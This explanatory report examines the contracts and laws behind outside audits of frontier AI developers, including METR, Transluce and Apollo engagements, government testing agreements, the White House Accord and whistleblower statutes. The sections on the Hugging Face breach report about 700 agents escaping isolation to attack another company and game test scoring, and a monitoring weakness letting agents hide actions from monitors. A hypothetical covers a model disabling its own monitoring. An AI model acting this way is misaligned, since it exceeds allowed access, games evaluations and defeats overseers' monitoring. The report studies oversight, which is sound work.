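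Often the developer promises that it has all necessary consents. This promise lets the testers seek compensation if a consent is missing, but it does not replace that consent. If Larkfield did not ask its supplier, the testers entered the supplier's machine without authorization and can only claim the cost from Larkfield.

### Confidentiality and publication

Developers will not show outsiders unreleased models without a confidentiality clause, so a contract without one usually gives only shallow access. A clause without exceptions is dangerous for the outsider, because an evaluator who finds evidence of a crime or immediate danger needs to know whom they may tell. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly addresses this by giving immunity under trade secret law to anyone, including a contractor, who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official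 or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or reports of findings that are alarming but legal.

A contract can name an internal recipient for such findings. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its staff can also take disagreements to that committee.

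The contract needs a clause on publication. Without one, the duty of confidentiality also covers the report, and the contract may even make the report the developer's property. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text before release and may ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

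The second restriction, the bar on publishing findings about internal models, is much more severe because it covers systems that outsiders have no other way to check. Transluce can argue against a requested redaction and may tell readers if the cuts affected its conclusions. But if it finds that an unreleased model deceives its overseers, OpenAI's board committee will read about it, and the public will learn of it only if OpenAI chooses to tell them.

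*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which OpenAI announced the work of Transluce and three other assessors, includes disclosure periods that give OpenAI the time it wanted to fix problems before publication. Security researchers have long accepted such delays, which are reasonable if the contract fixes a number of days. An open-ended right to "finish remediation" would reward the developer for not fixing a problem, because it could postpone the report until it did.

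### Payment, liability and insurance

The payment clause should separate the fee from the findings, normally by fixing the amount and the instalments in advance. An evaluator waiting for the last instalment has a reason to soften its findings. Transluce avoids the problem by taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. The lack of a fee does not make the agreement unenforceable, because the developer still provides access and the evaluator makes promises about secrecy and conduct. But the evaluator's donors then pay for the scrutiny of a company that could easily afford it.

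A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Suppose an evaluator's script crashes a training run and Larkfield loses three weeks of computing time, worth more than the evaluator's annual budget. Without a cap, one such mistake could bankrupt a small nonprofit, and its directors would be right to refuse the job. Commercial contracts often set the cap at the fees paid, or a multiple of them, but don't apply it to deliberate wrongdoing or breaches of confidentiality. When nobody pays a fee, that formula gives a cap of zero, so the parties have to choose a figure.

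The liability cap does not bind third parties whose servers the test damages, so the contract also needs an indemnity. Usually, the developer covers third-party claims arising from work within scope, and the tester covers those arising from work outside it. A carefully drafted scope makes it easier to tell who must cover a claim. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) advises companies that buy AI services to negotiate indemnities for harm caused by a model acting autonomously, and evaluators have at least as much reason to ask for them.

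An indemnity is useful only if the party giving it can pay, so insurance matters. Testing firms commonly carry professional liability cover and separate cyber cover, and clients ask for the certificates. Policies generally exclude deliberate crimes, so an insurer may refuse a claim by arguing that the access was unauthorized. The scope clause can therefore also help a firm keep its coverage. Some policies may also exclude generative AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it in general liability policies in January 2026. A firm that runs AI agents against other systems should check whether its policy contains one.

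### Termination

A termination clause sets out who can stop the work, how much notice they must give and which terms still apply afterward. Developers need to be able to halt a test immediately if it is causing damage. Evaluators need the right to publish what they have already found and to explain that the work ended early. Otherwise, the developer can block the report by ending the contract.

Even a well-drafted clause gives an outside evaluator little power to keep access once the developer has closed the account. The evaluator can sue for breach of contract, but American and English courts seldom order one party to keep working closely with another. They award money instead, and an unpaid evaluator has hardly any financial loss to prove. The right to speak after access ends therefore matters more in negotiations than the wording of the right to access.

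### Incident responders and their retainers

An incident leaves no time to negotiate these terms with a commercial responder, so companies sign a retainer beforehand. This is a standing contract under which the company buys a number of hours in advance and the responder commits to respond within a set time. Without one, Larkfield's lawyers would be arguing over a liability cap while an intruder copied the model weights, and the firm they phoned might be busy with a client who had paid for priority. The retainer should also be compatible with the company's cyber insurance, since some insurers reimburse only work done by firms they have approved.

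The central term is the responder's authority to isolate live systems, and it works best as a list of steps agreed before an incident. Blocking outbound traffic from the servers that store the weights disrupts little and may protect the company's main asset, so the responder might be allowed to do that without asking. Stopping a large training run wastes computing time, and taking the public service down interrupts every customer. For those two steps, Larkfield could name three executives, any one of whom can give approval by phone, and set a rule for what happens if none of them answers within fifteen minutes. The retainer should also provide a way to communicate outside the company's email, which the intruder may be reading.

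An incident responder's authority covers only the client's own systems. Spencer Fane notes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion of July 2026 and began containing it before learning that OpenAI's models were behind it. Hugging Face could disconnect its own machines and cancel its stolen credentials. Even as the victim, it would have needed OpenAI's permission to follow the agents back into OpenAI's network and switch them off.

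### Privilege and the Capital One report

In the United States, a law firm often hires the responder on the victim's behalf, because this may help keep the responder's report from plaintiffs. A breach brings lawsuits in which plaintiffs can demand the company's documents, and they most want a candid report on what the company did wrong. Two rules may protect that report. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and courts have extended it to experts who help a lawyer understand the facts. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can still obtain the server logs and question the engineers.

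The best-known test of this arrangement came after the American bank Capital One discovered in July 2019 that an intruder had copied data on roughly 106 million customers and applicants. The bank already had a master agreement with Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches, and a January 2019 statement of work for 285 hours of its time. Capital One then hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and within days the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a letter. Mandiant would provide the services in the existing statement of work on the same payment terms, but the lawyers would direct the work and receive the report.

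Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, and Capital One claimed work-product protection. In May 2020 Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to hand it over, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order in June. Although the bank clearly expected litigation, it also had to show that the report would have been substantially different without that prospect. The evidence suggested otherwise. Mandiant had done the work its January contract already required, and Capital One had recorded the retainer as a business-critical expense rather than a legal one. The bank had also given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountants, which suggested that people wanted it for ordinary business reasons.

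A lawyer's name on the engagement letter does not protect a contractor's work from disclosure if the work would have happened anyway. Capital One's retainer was a sensible precaution, but it became evidence against the company. By contrast, a court in 2015 let the retail chain Target withhold most of the material from an investigation that it had split between two teams from the same contractor. One team examined the breach for the company's ordinary purposes and the other helped its lawyers. English courts apply a stricter test. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the House of Lords ordered disclosure of an accident report that served both railway safety and expected litigation, because litigation was not its dominant purpose.

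The lesson for an AI developer is to keep two engagements. A responder under the standing retainer fixes the systems and writes a plain report that the company assumes outsiders will read. A second team, under a new contract that the lawyers pay for, analyses legal exposure in a report that few people see. This arrangement costs more and does not help the public, because the frankest analysis of why a model escaped or who stole the weights goes into the second report. An evaluator who intends to publish cannot work under the second kind of contract.

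### Government testers work by agreement too

The two government bodies that test the most advanced models for the United States and the United Kingdom do most of that work with the developers' permission. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024. It added three more companies in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

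Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. According to NIST, the parties renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the current administration's priorities. NIST's announcement includes neither an end date nor a procedure for leaving.

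The Next Web reports that the agreements are not contracts and that companies can withdraw at any time. It also says the arrangement has "no legal basis", which is true only in the sense that no law compels companies to take part. NIST's founding statute lets it enter into contracts and cooperative research arrangements, and a company's consent can make access lawful without a binding contract. But CAISI has no subpoena power and cannot delay a launch, so a company that found a dangerous ability in its model could lawfully withhold the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

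The UK AI Security Institute is in a similar position. Ministers set it up in 2023 inside a government department, and no statute gave it powers of entry or search. British departments can make agreements without a specific Act of Parliament, so the institute can sign agreements with developers, and its testers have whatever rights the developers grant. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes OpenAI's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. From May 2025, the British testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in weekly rounds, using tools unavailable to the public.

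### What Executive Order 14409 leaves voluntary

President Trump's order of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a framework for government access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers would then have the option to ask the government whether a model counts, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

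All three are optional, and the label creates no duty. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Under another section, the order creates no right that a party could enforce in court, so a developer that lent its model for 30 days and did not get it back could not sue under the order. It would need a term in its own agreement, and the order leaves agencies to work out what confidentiality and security terms are "appropriate".

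Spencer Fane found that the 1 August deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework. Three days later, the White House met the large developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the resulting rules stayed unpublished, which annoyed smaller AI companies. The scheme is voluntary, but a small developer cannot easily volunteer for terms it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has refused.

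Developers make "voluntary" agreements under varying degrees of pressure. Anthropic agreed to give the government access to future models before release as part of the settlement that ended an export-control order against it in June 2026. No statute required that promise, but the Commerce Department kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke it.

### The White House Accord

The broadest push towards outside audits came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of about a page. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". First, the company monitors its models' abilities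 and alignment during training and use, and guards against models that hack other systems. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies had promised much of this before the White House set dates for it. According to CNA (2026), each signatory is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The list of companies at the December meeting includes SpaceX instead of xAI.

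As National Law Review points out, the accord does not define an independent auditor. It sets no qualifications or test methods, gives the auditor no right to see anything, and does not require anyone to publish the results. A signatory could meet the December date by hiring a firm for a narrow review of one control. The accord thus pushes developers to sign a contract with an auditor but leaves every clause discussed above open to negotiation.

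The accord itself provides no legal consequence for a signatory that hires no auditor by the deadline, and it puts no agency in charge. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. A customer could not sue for breach either, because the accord reads as a statement of commitments, not a bargain with the public.

A company that misleads people about its compliance could still be liable under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive statements that matter to consumers. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in the Privacy Shield, a voluntary transatlantic data-protection scheme. By analogy, it could act against a developer that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned. It would be much harder to pursue a developer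 that signed a commitment in good faith, missed the deadline and admitted doing so. Publicly traded signatories could also be liable under securities law if they misinform investors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an FTC investigation of several AI companies that is likely to compel documents and testimony from executives.

Although the accord is voluntary, some state laws require the companies they cover to undergo audits. Following the accord also carries some legal risk. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, and according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

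### Speed and depth against the power to withdraw

Supporters of voluntary agreements can point to their speed. CAISI had tested models dozens of times before Congress passed any law requiring such tests, and it went from two partner companies to five without a vote. When a new administration wanted different priorities, it renegotiated the agreements. A statute would have needed amendment, and a company could have challenged it in court.

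A contract can also give outsiders more access than a legal order. Legislators have to describe in advance what an inspector may demand, whereas a willing developer can provide a model without its safeguards, assign an engineer to explain odd results and extend the work if the assessors find something. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what its assessors may receive: model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, and talks with the researchers responsible. Few regulators could order all of that today. OpenAI also said the engagements support its commitments under the accord, which suggests that a commitment can influence a company even without penalties.

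One objection to these contracts is that the developer controls what outsiders can see. In Apollo Research's four-month engagement at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, rejects the whole approach, calling technology companies' efforts at self-regulation "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

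In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. In November, Transluce, one of the four assessors, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. METR, another assessor, got a narrower assignment than it had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that people should welcome OpenAI's voluntary pilots but still say clearly that they fall short of the pledge. Nobody could have sued over the difference, because Altman had only made a public statement and the assessors' rights came from the contracts they later signed.

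This episode points to a less visible problem than withdrawal midway through an audit, the objection critics raise most readily. A developer that cancels an audit has to explain itself to reporters, but it attracts far less notice if it grants slightly less access at the start or declines to renew. The best protection so far is a contractual right to describe the limits on access. Transluce has one, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats its right to explain the conditions of its work as an essential part of the deal. Such clauses discourage refusals by companies that care what customers and legislators think. They do little once the public stops paying attention, and they cannot make a developer sign again. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If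 OpenAI dislikes the first report, it can drop the second assessment without breaking a contract.

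## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers risk losing control of their most advanced systems. In 2026 its staff worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic under a series of agreements, and what they could tell the public changed from one agreement to the next.

In its early years, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under nondisclosure agreements. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that those findings would affect a release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes this work as informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits.

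By February 2026 METR could get better terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might deliberately cause harm. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and to unpublished evidence about how it controls its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which of their unpublished evidence went into the public report, but according to METR they "had no editorial control", so they could not change the conclusions METR drew from evidence they withheld.

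METR also put a notice at the top of the report stating that, apart from cuts noted in the text, none of the four companies had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether the cuts matter without seeing what was removed. METR has kept the notice in its later reports, and it has proved necessary.

### The investigation after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when about 700 of them, which were supposed to be working in isolation, worked together to break into Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. OpenAI then asked three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

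Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and joined as METR's contractor. The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening, planning to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they had asked how it compiled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August, after they had criticized gaps in the data. They spent six days there in total, and the report came out on 26 August.

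OpenAI chose to start the period under investigation on 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to the software server behind the incident, and to end it on 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened. The investigators could not check the claim about 26 June because it was out of scope. The period also excluded events that OpenAI has described publicly. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

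The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did the reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

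METR had published its own list of questions for such investigations the day before, and the first six resemble questions on that list. OpenAI asked for the seventh. A developer has an obvious interest in that question, since blaming the test draws attention away from the model. The question was still fair, and Wijk and colleagues found that many of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

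The agreement left out three other questions on METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The parties also excluded the issues a victim or a regulator would probably have started with: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

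Of the four acts that need separate permission, the agreement mainly covered inspection. The investigators could run experiments on the data with a public OpenAI model, but they could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The decision is easy to defend as containment, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same thing again. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they requested data and OpenAI supplied it. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

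### Checking evidence that the developer selected

Outsiders who have to ask for records need a way to tell whether they are complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method misses agents that took part in ways the search terms did not cover. For the third visit, OpenAI provided another 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, using a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all.

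The investigators then tested the collection by picking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most transcripts lacked some of the agent's actions. An evaluator without access to the servers can use this method wherever a developer supplies two kinds of record of the same events. The method was limited here because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the message board. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

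METR took no fee but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people could not have read them in that time, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

The credits are probably a smaller problem than the use of Sol to read the transcripts and summarize the evidence, because Sol made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying to them, but they could not rule it out. A future contract could provide for a model from another company, or at least the right to run one on the developer's premises.

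OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work. At their request, it raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It had not promised to do so, and without the increase the report would have been less thorough.

### What OpenAI could remove, and what it did not have to

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides then looked for wording to describe each cut. The private report contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to the notice at the top of the public report, it removed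 nothing else important to the conclusions.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the authors changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they write that METR depends on good working relations with the companies, and that they knew "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They say this pressure affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

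They deserve credit for saying so, but a reader cannot tell which judgment calls they mean. OpenAI's influence came from METR's hope that OpenAI or another company would invite it to do more evaluations. The contract did not give OpenAI this influence, and a better redaction clause would not have removed it. Accident investigators with a legal right to enter do not depend on being invited.

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood did a second job at OpenAI on worse terms. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot from 21 July to 11 August in which each nonprofit sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on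 site.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on this second job, and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The other METR team working at OpenAI at the same time could tell readers about redactions, because the two teams had negotiated different terms. The evaluators on the second job found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

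### How Anthropic came to give up its veto

The breach led both companies to promise outside scrutiny publicly. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But people familiar with private talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's position had begun to shift in talks with some evaluators.

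Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish, while it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information redacted, not approval over whole reports.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could carry secrets to rivals. The talks covered having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Secrets could leak even if every evaluator is honest, because an organization that holds the secrets of several developers is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed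 its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

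Press accounts differ on the restrictions covering customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model's network). Reuters reports that all three are off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article, lists them as material Anthropic may remove from a report. The difference matters particularly for architecture. If METR's staff may see the design, they can judge whether it makes a model harder to monitor even if they can't publish it, but otherwise they have to take Anthropic's word.

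METR is the only evaluator so far in the top tier of a three-tier scheme that Anthropic is still developing. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

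The scheme rewards trust built up over time, which is sensible for Anthropic, since it has little reason to open its files to a firm it barely knows. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators move up. First-tier evaluators cannot publish without permission, and those hoping for promotion have the same reason for tact that METR described after its work at OpenAI.

The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms clearly meet the proposal on redactions. As for interviews, UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is useful because it gives employees the company's permission to talk.

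### The November report on Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data such as computing budgets, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with researchers. The assessment did not result from the October grant. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the work began well before the embedded evaluators' programme and is separate from it.

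*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's text, includes the notice on redactions. Under the terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. But Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative, and METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

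METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it counted models Anthropic had not released. An outsider with access only to public models could not have corrected the earlier figure in this way.

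Readers can check very little of the reasoning behind the figure. METR reported that it had found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months, for example, but Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

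"We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. The second reason is serious, and it would apply even to an evaluator with perfect legal rights. But Anthropic also profits from secrecy, and it alone judged which details were dangerous to publish and which were only commercially sensitive. METR's notice could alert readers to this problem but not solve it.

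| Engagement | What the outsiders could use | What the developer could remove | What they could say about the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four developers, February to March | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, unpublished evidence | Unpublished evidence it did not approve | Whether cuts mattered to the conclusions |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation, some staff | Sensitive information; only a broad summary was for the public | No independent right to disclose them |
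| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, 29 July to 16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, message records, nine researchers | Any non-public information except general scope and terms | Whether cuts mattered, in wording worked out with OpenAI |
| Research speed at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | Internal metrics, unreleased models' scores, interviews | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts and whether findings depended on them |
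| Embedded access at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Systems similar to those of its risk teams | Narrowly defined categories | Open dispute, without revealing the content |

### OpenAI's contracts of November

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, a month after Anthropic's announcement. ITPro reports that METR will run separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will help debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish them.

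Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, go into the most detail about what an evaluator may do with something an employee says, a matter the contracts with METR had left to courtesy. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

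The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee's casual remark can be wrong and a report that relied on it would mislead readers. But the rule also lets OpenAI learn what its employees have been saying. If an engineer mentions a suppressed test result, Apollo may have to take the remark to the company before using it, and it can protect the engineer only by finding the result some other way.

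*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if somebody whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who have not been approved in advance.

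The OpenAI contracts focus more on controlling conversation than Anthropic's grant does. That is a plausible response to fear of leaks, but the contracts came five weeks after OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers in a dispute in which contact with METR played a part.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

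All three researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still exceed its scope, by sending a file the evaluator should not have or by using a private channel. But a company that wants to stop inconvenient conversations can nearly always find a rule about sensitive information that an employee has broken, especially if nobody has written down what employees may tell evaluators. Outsiders cannot tell which happened here without seeing the messages,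 the policy and OpenAI's agreement with METR.

The dismissals affect evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee deciding whether to mention a worrying result now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute about information, and that at least one of them connects it with METR.

### Whether whistleblower law protects such conversations

California has the most specific American law on this. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. Developers of the models trained with the most computation may not punish covered employees for certain disclosures, or adopt contracts or policies that prevent those disclosures.

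Suppose an engineer at Larkfield finds logs showing that an unreleased model has been switching off its own monitoring. The engineer tells an embedded evaluator from a nonprofit, and Larkfield fires the engineer. Whether the engineer has a claim under SB 53 depends on who made the disclosure, what it contained and who received it.

The engineer must be a covered employee, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who works on safeguards should qualify, but a marketing colleague who saw the same logs would not. The engineer must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more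 than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that disables its own monitoring might pose such a danger, depending on what else it can do.

The claim fails because of who received the disclosure. The Act protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A private evaluator is none of these. An embedded evaluator may work beside Larkfield's staff on a Larkfield laptop, and may have the job of investigating this kind of problem, but is employed by the nonprofit, not by Larkfield.

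If the engineer had told a tester from CAISI, the Act would probably have protected the disclosure because it would have gone to a federal authority. The only legal difference between telling CAISI and telling METR is who employs the tester, even though METR might be testing the same model that month and might know more about it.

California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any field who report violations of law, but it similarly covers only reports to public bodies, superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate. California courts also let employees sue when a dismissal violates a fundamental public policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation. In such a suit, Larkfield would argue that the legislature considered whom AI workers may safely tell and left out private evaluators. Federal labour law protects employees who act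 together over their working conditions, even when they appeal to outsiders, but a model's behaviour is not usually a working condition.

The three OpenAI researchers' contact with METR is unlikely to be their strongest basis for a claim under these statutes. They would have a stronger claim if they had raised the same concerns with their managers, because the law protects that. Under SB 53, an employee must show that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A documented breach of information policy could be enough if it was serious and the company treats similar breaches by other employees the same way.

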